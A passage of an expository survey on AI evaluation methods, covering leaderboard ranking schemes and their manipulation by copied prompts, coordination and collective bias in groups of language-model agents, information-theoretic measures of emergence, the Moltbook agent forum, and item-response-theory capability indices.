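A game can have many such equilibria. The method looks for one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats for the others. Several equilibria may remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings, so nobody has to choose between them. Copying an agent or task doesn't change the ratings, because the copy only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had to meet. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings differ from those of Nash averaging only by a constant.

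Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each picked a model, and a third picked a task and earned more when the two models' scores differed more. Four models tied for first place, one each from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Each had its own strength. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was strong at summarising, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at writing code. A model that did best on every task would still have come first.

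| Method | Effect of a copied agent | Effect of a copied task | Where it applies | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Changes scores | Changes scores | Any game | Any account of cycles |
| Elo | Changes ratings | Changes ratings | Symmetric two-player zero-sum games | Accurate predictions when results are not transitive |
| Nash averaging | None | None | Two-player zero-sum games | Control of the weights; stability under small changes |
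| α-Rank | Changes ratings | Changes ratings | Any number of players | Protection against copies |
| Maximal lotteries | None | Adds a vote | Any tasks that can order the agents | The size of differences within a task |
| Deviation ratings | None | None | Any number of players | Control of the weights; often a single winner |

### Copied prompts on language-model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, is the best-known ranking of language models by direct comparison. A user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site first used Elo and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula for the probability of a win but fits the ratings to all the votes at once. Bradley–Terry therefore shares Elo's assumption of transitivity and its sensitivity to copies.

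Anyone can submit the same prompt many times. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how such repetition affects rankings, using 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also came first. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 additions, its Elo rank had dropped substantially. It stayed first even after 500 in a ranking based on the equilibrium of a game in which two players pick models and a third picks prompts. A model that judges its own answers may favour them, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality. But both rankings used the same judgements, so comparing the two methods is still informative.

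The guarantee covers only exact copies, although Liu and colleagues found that near-copies changed the equilibrium ranking gradually. The ranking also depended on which equilibrium they chose. Gemini led alone under a Nash equilibrium, but a coarse correlated equilibrium gave a three-way tie.

In a simulation by the same group, each new model had to achieve the highest rating so far. Under Elo, successive models kept improving at the skill the prompts tested most often, while under equilibrium ratings they spread their improvements across different skills. A company that trains its models to rank higher on an Elo leaderboard may therefore neglect skills that few users test.

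Liu and colleagues consider voting methods inadequate for an open leaderboard because these methods protect only against copied models. They disagree with Lanctot and colleagues about what a repeated prompt means. Repetition shows what people need if a thousand users independently ask for help with spreadsheets, but it should not count if one person submits the same request a thousand times to help a favourite model. The prompts look the same, so the evaluator needs to know who sent them.

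### How submissions and voters change the order

Companies can also rise in a ranking by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed a few companies to test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on the site.

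To measure the effect, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise, and a 17-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 52%. Publishing only the higher score biases the result upward. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will on average score about 20 points too high. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

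Singh and colleagues also found that the site had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing users 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retired models contained 47. A retired model's rating depends on the opponents and prompts it faced while it was active. If users' prompts change afterwards, that rating is no longer comparable with newer ones.

Access to the site's data gives companies another advantage. When the researchers raised arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mixture, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks barely improved.

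The order also depends on who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed LMArena votes on 23 models from April to July 2025 and found pairs whose winner changed with the language of the prompt. Suppose users writing in English prefer model A 55% of the time, and users writing in Russian prefer model B 60% of the time. A then leads only if more than two thirds of the votes come from English prompts. A change in the site's audience could reverse the order even if the models and each user's preferences stayed the same.

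### How much real intransitivity there is

Xing tested whether votes from Chatbot Arena contain more cyclic structure than chance would produce. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with few votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared log odds. In votes simulated from a perfectly transitive statistical model, noise alone produced a cyclic part of 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% in one simulation in 20. Real intransitivity is therefore likely, but it is small. A vote carries at most one bit of information, and Xing estimates that describing each model by a single rating loses about 0.0013 bits per vote after correction for noise.

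The votes come from many users with different prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even if every user is consistent. The excess was largest for coding prompts. Xing suggests that voters overlook differences that are hard to check, but notes that the data do not establish this as the cause.

Direct competition between language models can be even more orderly. *Game Arena* (2026) had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players have to work out one another's hidden roles. The head-to-head results contained no cycle, and every ranking method gave the same order. If coin tosses had decided the winner of each of the 28 pairs, the chance of no cycle would have been about one in 6,700. The winning margins could still have a cyclic part, as with X, Y and Z above, and the result covers only one game.

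Cycles are more frequent when a language model acts as the judge. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models compared pairs of long answers to the same question. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. These cycles are inconsistencies in the judge and do not show that the models that wrote the answers have cyclic strengths. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) proposes asking for judgements on altered versions of each prompt and removing inconsistent patterns before ranking the models. This makes a leaderboard more consistent but could remove real cycles.

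*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) helps distinguish noise from real intransitivity. If each item has a single underlying strength and the strengths are evenly spaced, random errors produce cycles almost only among items ranked close together, because upsets between distant items are very rare. Repeated cycles among models ranked far apart would therefore be much stronger evidence that no single order fits than cycles among close ones.

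Cycles are easier to find when a ranking combines different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models on the subjects of MMLU, using measures that included accuracy, running time and output length. For each set of three measures, it treated one model as better than another if at least two of the measures favored it, and it found that cycles were widespread. It counted a subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the count shows how easily cycles arise but not how many models they affect.

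## Coordination in groups of language-model agents

A leaderboard scores each agent separately, even when the agents play against one another. To measure coordination, evaluators need a way to tell whether a group does something its members do not. They can compare the group with a single agent, but the result depends on how they test that agent. They can also compare the group with a null model, which keeps some features of the group's data, such as each agent's habits, but contains no coordination.

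### Conventions that no agent proposed

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models played a naming game earlier used with people. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists both letters and the points from each of its last five meetings. The prompt does not mention a population, and agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement.

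Populations of 24 copies of the same model settled on one letter after a period in which several were about equally common. Three of the four models tested had a shared convention by the 15th round of pairings, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached consensus at a similar speed.

The letters are interchangeable, so over many runs each should win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly preferred A from the start, so every population ended up with A. When the list had ten letters and left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no significant preference in their first choice, yet their populations still favoured certain letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

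A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a group can come to favor one option. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. At their second meeting they chose it 48.7% of the time, and at their third, 56.3%. The difference came from how they reacted to particular histories. Agents that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Once M is slightly more common, agents that choose it succeed more often and keep choosing it, so the difference grows.

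Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly a population holds a convention by adding agents that always use the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest of the population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations gave up the weaker letter even when none were added.

### Predicting the group from one agent

An agent that remembers five meetings and has two words to choose from can be in 1,365 different memory states. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded a model's probability of choosing each word in every state. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations without running the model again, and the results closely matched those from populations of actual model agents. The collective bias was therefore already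 present in the individual agent's responses. Testing an agent with an empty memory misses this bias because it covers only one of the 1,365 states.

The simulations also showed that the bias depends on group size. Individual Llama agents slightly preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. Above a certain size, the same word won every run that reached consensus. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words, so a test with 24 agents may not show how a large deployment will behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a milder effect of size in a different set-up, in which agents see the whole group's opinion. It fitted the same type of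 curve to groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence was about the same or stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to be weaker.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) extended the approach to social networks. Each of 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model, saw a political post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The researchers first measured one agent's response by asking it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharers. When two of its 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

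Predictions based on the full set of responses matched the spread of posts through the simulated networks well, including the point at which a post began to reach most agents. Predictions based on the fraction alone were wrong, and the errors grew when agents differed more in their number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini note that accurate predictions are to be expected when agents have no memory and decide only from the prompt. Agents with long histories and many tools can face far too many situations for anyone to measure them all.

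*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in repeated cooperation games on networks. The groups of models reproduced the overall course of cooperation in human groups, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people. A match between groups is therefore weak evidence that the individual agents behave like people.

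### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offered a simpler explanation for the naming results. The models' training data probably includes the scientific literature on such games, so the agents might be reproducing published findings. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would converge.

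In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models had described a two-player game. When the researchers asked directly, every model tested said it faced a single opponent. In a population, a player that keeps using its first successful letter would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs first succeed with different letters. Knowing that coordination games converge also gives no reason to favour M over Q, and the favoured letter differed between models.

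The reply is convincing on collective bias but weaker on the agreement itself, because a model that has learned to repeat successes and copy its partner after failures already has most of what a population needs to converge. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that cannot have been in their training data, but acknowledge that inventing a scientifically interesting one is hard.

### Information that only the whole group carries

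Coordination is easy to see in the naming game because all the agents end up using the same letter. In many other tasks, agents coordinate well by doing different things, so researchers need a more general measure. Several have used information theory.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For variables X and Y,

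I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero only if the variables are independent.

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If two fair coins determine the inputs, learning one input leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone carries zero bits about the output, while both together carry one bit. Information that is available only from the inputs jointly is called synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives an encrypted letter and its key as another example. Two copies of an unencrypted letter show the opposite, redundancy, because either one is enough.

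Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources carry about a target into redundancy (Red), synergy (Syn) and the information unique to each source (U₁ and U₂):

- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + U₁ + U₂ + Syn
- I(X₁; Y) = Red + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = Red + U₂

There are three equations and four unknowns. Subtracting the last two equations from the first gives

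Syn − Red = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

so ordinary information theory determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either.

| Target Y, for inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal chance | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Syn − Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of two inputs that are always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
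| Copy of the first of two independent inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Record of both independent inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is at the centre of a long dispute. The inputs are independent and each supplies a different half of the record, so most people would say there is no redundancy and hence no synergy, but Williams and Beer's measure gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Researchers have since proposed many replacements, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. No measure can have all the properties researchers have asked for, because some of those properties contradict one another.

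Researchers apply the method to agents by taking the agents' present actions as the sources and a later state of the group as the target. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a group's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This meaning of "emergent" is unrelated to its use for abilities that appear as a single model grows.

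### A guessing game without communication

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used the method to test groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not see one another's guesses and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

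When ten agents must guess numbers that add up to a target, they will usually fail if they all reason alike. If the target is 247 and everyone guesses 24, the total is 240, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 25, the total is 250, which is too high, and the group keeps alternating between the two. To reach 247, three agents could stay at 24 while the other seven guess 25, so the agents have to differ in a way that suits the target.

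Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, a job and a personality. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and were also told to consider what others might guess and to complement it. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so any difference in coordination had to be found in the pattern of guesses.

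Riedl expressed each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, recorded it in most analyses only as high or low, and calculated three main measures:

- Pairwise synergy is the synergy that two agents' present guesses have about both of their next guesses. The group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.
- The whole-group score is I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′), where V is the group's present error, V′ is its next error and Xₖ is agent k's present guess. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate predictions added together.
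- The triplet measure is the information that three agents' guesses have about the group's next error. Riedl also compared it with the information from the best two of the three.

A separate statistical model tested whether agents kept to consistently high or low guesses, as they would if they had taken on roles.

### Why a group can seem coordinated by chance

Mutual information cannot be negative, so random errors in small samples do not cancel out around zero. Suppose someone tosses two unrelated coins twice. With probability 1/4, both coins change sides between the first toss and the second. Each coin's result then perfectly predicts the other's within the sample, and the estimated mutual information is one bit. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero.

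For larger samples, the average excess is approximately (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where r and s are the numbers of values the two variables can take and n is the number of observations. Two agents' guesses have four possible combinations, and so do their next guesses. Over 20 rounds, the excess is about 0.32 bits for the joint information but only 0.11 bits for the information from each agent alone. Synergy minus redundancy therefore comes out about 0.11 bits too high. The whole-group score comes out about 0.32 bits too low, because the ten terms that its formula subtracts are all inflated.

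Neither measure can therefore be compared directly with zero. Riedl used estimators that reduce the error and compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. Swapping the guesses among agents within each round leaves every total unchanged but breaks the link between an agent and its role. Rearranging short blocks of rounds breaks the links between one period and the next. Riedl subtracted the median score of the shuffled data from the real score. For a stricter baseline, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically halve the range, then removed the behaviour they would produce.

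### What Riedl found

The whole-group score was above its baseline in all three conditions, but the effect was small. After Riedl removed steady trends in the guesses, the median was 0.07 bits. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling hundreds of groups and is weak for any single group.

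The results for pairwise synergy depended heavily on the baseline:

| Pairwise synergy in GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that passed individually, two levels of guess | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value with three levels, steady trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| p-value with three levels, mechanical search removed | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy. The plain and persona groups seem coordinated and the theory-of-mind groups do not when steady trends are removed, but the pattern reverses when mechanical search is removed. Riedl argues that the second baseline is better because it excludes patterns that appear when agents separately follow the same feedback, and attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. The argument is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of several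 analyses is modest support.

The triplet measure gave a clearer result, with three agents' guesses predicting the group's next error in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but not in the other two conditions. The best pair of agents predicted the error about as well as all three, so the instruction to think about others made the groups more orderly without adding information found only in triplets. Agents with personas also differed from one another more consistently, especially when given this instruction.

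Synergy is hard to link to success because successful groups stop early. Groups that fail play longer, so they have more time to develop patterns and the researcher has more data for detecting them. Riedl therefore measured synergy over only the first ten rounds. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

In tests on four other models, pairwise synergy was significant overall for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups solved the task in only 5.5% to 14% of runs. Groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% to 75% of runs, yet the pooled test of their whole-group score was not significant. The measures therefore detect patterns in how agents behave together, but they cannot replace measuring how well the group performs.

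### Agents that never interact

The whole-group score depends on how the researcher defines the group-level variable. Suppose there are many pairs of agents, and each agent picks 0 or 1 at random and repeats it forever, ignoring its partner. If the group-level variable is whether the two choices match, it never changes, so its current value gives one bit of information about its future value. Neither agent's choice alone gives any information about whether they will match. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, even though the agents don't interact. If the group-level variable is instead the first agent's choice, that agent alone provides the whole bit, and the score is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

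Pairwise synergy has a related problem. Its target is both agents' next choices, which for these pairs is the disputed last row of the earlier table. Riedl's main analysis used Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, and a check used an alternative that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-agent values. Both measures give the pair one bit of synergy, so their agreement does not protect against this error. Shuffling in blocks of two rounds gives only partial protection, because it keeps about half of the links between consecutive rounds. Some of the synergy in the plain condition may come from agents whose guesses are predictable from their own earlier ones, which would explain why it vanished under the stricter baseline.

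Riedl used the group's error as the group-level variable because the agents are trying to reduce it, and repeated the analysis with a statistical summary of the guesses. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine the parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure. They recommend choosing these on theoretical grounds and checking that the result holds under other choices. The number of terms grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more, so studies of larger groups usually examine pairs or triplets and can miss synergy that involves more agents.

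### Ninety thousand agents on a forum

Experiments with 10 or 24 identical agents leave out most of what happens when many people release their own agents. The first large example of this was Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, which opened on 28 January 2026. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) presents a three-task evaluation framework built on a public archive of the forum's first three weeks, with 90,704 active agents and 2.73 million interactions. The results are meant as baselines for later systems.

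The first task is to find roles. Yee and Koh described each agent by five features of its position in the network of replies and mentions, such as how many agents it replied to, and sorted the agents into clusters. One cluster of barely active agents contained 93.5% of the agents. The clusters were well separated, scoring 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, but Yee and Koh warn that this mostly reflects the gap between active and inactive agents. Repeated sampling showed that the clusters were stable, but unequal activity alone might still produce them. Researchers could test this by shuffling who replied to whom while keeping each agent's number of replies.

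The second task is to follow how information spreads. Yee and Koh counted a cascade whenever at least two agents used the same phrase of two to five words, and found 10,323. Most were small, but a few were enormous. In one statistical model, an agent's chance of adopting a phrase rose with each exposure, but by less each time. In a second model, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh describe both results as saturation, but over the first few exposures adoption becomes more likely in the first model and less likely in the second. One possible reason is that agents inclined to use a phrase adopt it early, so those that remain after many exposures are less inclined to use it.

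The third task is to measure collaboration. Of 60,045 technical discussions, 164 involved at least three agents, had at least five comments and lasted at least 30 minutes. Yee and Koh scored these from 0 to 1 for containing code (0.3), valid syntax (0.2), tests (0.2) and good comments (0.3). Only 11 reached the threshold of 0.5, and the average was 0.88 standard deviations below that of similar threads by single agents. Working together seems to have lowered the scores considerably, but Yee and Koh point out that harder problems may attract longer discussions with more participants. The scoring rule also matters, because a discussion that solved a problem in words alone could score at most 0.3 and would count as a failure.

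### Human influence on the agents

Moltbook became famous for agents that seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate such behaviour from human prompting. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. To measure how irregularly an account posted, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

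Li classifies 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by people (above 1). None of six famous themes began with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", echoed suggestions in the platform's instructions. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the main comment data, almost all on a single day. Security researchers whom Li cites found that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents.

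Timing is an imperfect indicator of human influence. Technical faults can make an agent post irregularly, and a person can write the instructions for an agent that posts at regular intervals. Promotional wording and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, two other possible signs of human influence, were unrelated to timing. Li concludes that the indicators capture different aspects of influence, but the lack of correlation also means that they lack convergent validity.

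Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if attentive owners returned first. But over the first few days, the share of autonomous accounts was far higher than before the shutdown. Li's explanation is that these accounts needed no manual set-up. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less than it first seems to.

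These findings also affect Yee and Koh's baselines, because their data cover the same weeks. If one person runs hundreds of accounts from the same template, the accounts' shared phrases will look like a cascade even though no agent influenced another.

### Similar agents and a single population

Even without human intervention, agents may behave alike because they have similar training. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, consider this a distinctive feature of groups of language models, whose members start with extensive knowledge and social assumptions. The populations that all chose the letter A are a clear example of agreement that required no interaction. On Moltbook, two copies of one model could use the same five-word phrase without either having seen the other's post. Yee and Koh could not separate the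 effects of shared models from those of interaction, because the archive does not record which model each agent used.

Other evidence suggests that the agents had little influence on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and that the forum developed no stable consensus. In the timing study, only about 1% of the links between agents were reciprocated, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes a later dataset, a known risk of such platforms is that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of the training data. That drift would make agents more alike even without contact. A direct test would give the same models the same instructions and news but hide other agents' posts. Any cascades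 that still appeared would show how much similarity arises without interaction.

Even with such a control, the archive would cover only one Moltbook. Its agents share one forum, one set of rules and one history, so studying many of them does not measure how much the results would vary if the forum started again. Yee and Koh therefore present their figures as specific to the platform and invite others to apply the same tasks elsewhere. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues could have shown with a single run that 24 agents can agree on a letter, but they needed repeated runs, up to 40 for each model, to find that some letters won more often than others.

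## One capability scale for many models and benchmarks

A benchmark score describes a single test, just as Yee and Koh's figures describe a single platform. Scoring 60% on a hard test may take more ability than scoring 90% on an easy one, and no test stays useful indefinitely. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores cannot rise much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. To track progress for longer than one test stays useful, researchers use a statistical model to estimate a latent variable, a quantity that isn't observed directly, from results on many tests.

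### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory does this question by question. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the S-shaped function in METR's formula for success, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time if a = 1, and 88% of the time if a = 2.

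Suppose that three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, all with a = 1, and that a model gets the first two right and the third wrong. Each possible ability makes this pattern more or less probable:

| Ability | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | Chance on question 3 | Probability of right, right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% | 32% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 47% |
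| 1.24 | 90% | 78% | 32% | 48% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 73% | 25% |

The best estimate of the model's ability is 1.24, where its chances of answering the three questions correctly add up to two, the number it got right. Three questions leave this estimate imprecise, since an ability of 0 or 3 would still make these answers more than half as likely as an ability of 1.24 does. If the model had answered all three correctly, a higher ability would always fit better, and the estimate would be infinite. A saturated test therefore gives only a lower limit on ability.

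Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together with the abilities, from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly.

### Why the zero and unit are arbitrary

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. All these versions fit the answers equally well, so the statistician has to choose a zero and a unit. Because the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, ratios between abilities or between difficulties are meaningless.

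Each test has its own zero and unit until something links it to other tests. Suppose models A and B score 73% and 50% on one benchmark, while C and D score 73% and 50% on another. These results don't show whether A is better than C, because either benchmark could be harder.

Suppose B also takes the second benchmark and scores 88%. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1 and the first has a difficulty of 0, then A is at 1 and B is at 0. B's score on the second benchmark puts it two units above that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore −2. C is then at −1, two units below A, even though A and C had the same score.

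One shared model is not enough to determine whether the two benchmarks have the same discrimination. If A also takes the second benchmark and scores 98.2%, the only solution is a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −1, and C's estimated capability rises to −0.5. If A had scored 97%, the estimated discrimination would be about 1.5. An error of one point near the top of a benchmark can badly distort the link, so the best linking models score near the middle of the range on both benchmarks. Questions that appear in both benchmarks can also link them, even if no model has taken both.

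### Epoch AI's common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability.

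The data came from Epoch AI's own tests and from outside sources. Ho and colleagues excluded any model tested on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link the benchmarks poorly. This left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with about four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores missing. The researchers set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

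Gaps in such tables are rarely random. Truong and Koyejo describe a programming benchmark whose table is only 88.8% full because developers ran the older models on earlier, smaller sets of problems. The missing entries therefore depend on a model's age, which is related to its ability. Ho and colleagues point to a related problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and estimates of their difficulty are probably too high.

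The single number predicts scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. Capability was also closely related to the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), which was not used in the estimates. The fitted formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so its predicted horizon is about three hours. METR's own estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes.

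The errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension of this kind in nearly the same data and called it "Claudiness". A single number summarizes these models well, but it leaves out differences that matter when choosing a model for a particular job.

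### What the index depends on

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the method to new results as they appear, with a different zero and unit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic has its own version, which combines public and internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic introduced this version in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview.

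Because the index uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count about twice as much, even though no answer has changed.

The simple formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. In a later analysis of one benchmark, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the achievable range. For MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, this would turn GPT-4's 86.4% into 90.3% and GPT-4.1's 90.2% into 95.9%. The gap between the two models would then be about 2.5 times as large on the formula's log-odds scale.

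Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the index, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they allowed the rate to change once, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index at the same date, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. However, the method is prone to false alarms, finding an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

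A claim about acceleration also requires an interval scale. If the best models of four successive years have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress is steady. If these values are squared, the order stays the same, but progress seems to accelerate because the values become 1, 4, 9 and 16. As with item response theory, the results may establish only the order. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions. METR's trend shows a similar change, which is some evidence that the acceleration is not an artefact of the scale, but that trend also depends on the choice to use the logarithm of human time.

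### Capability or model size

A latent variable in a statistical model can also represent something other than what researchers meant to measure. A latent factor model uses a few unobserved quantities, called factors, to explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In a February 2026 thesis on construct validity, Kearns argues that these factors are often proxies for model size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, which is enough to make unrelated skills correlate.

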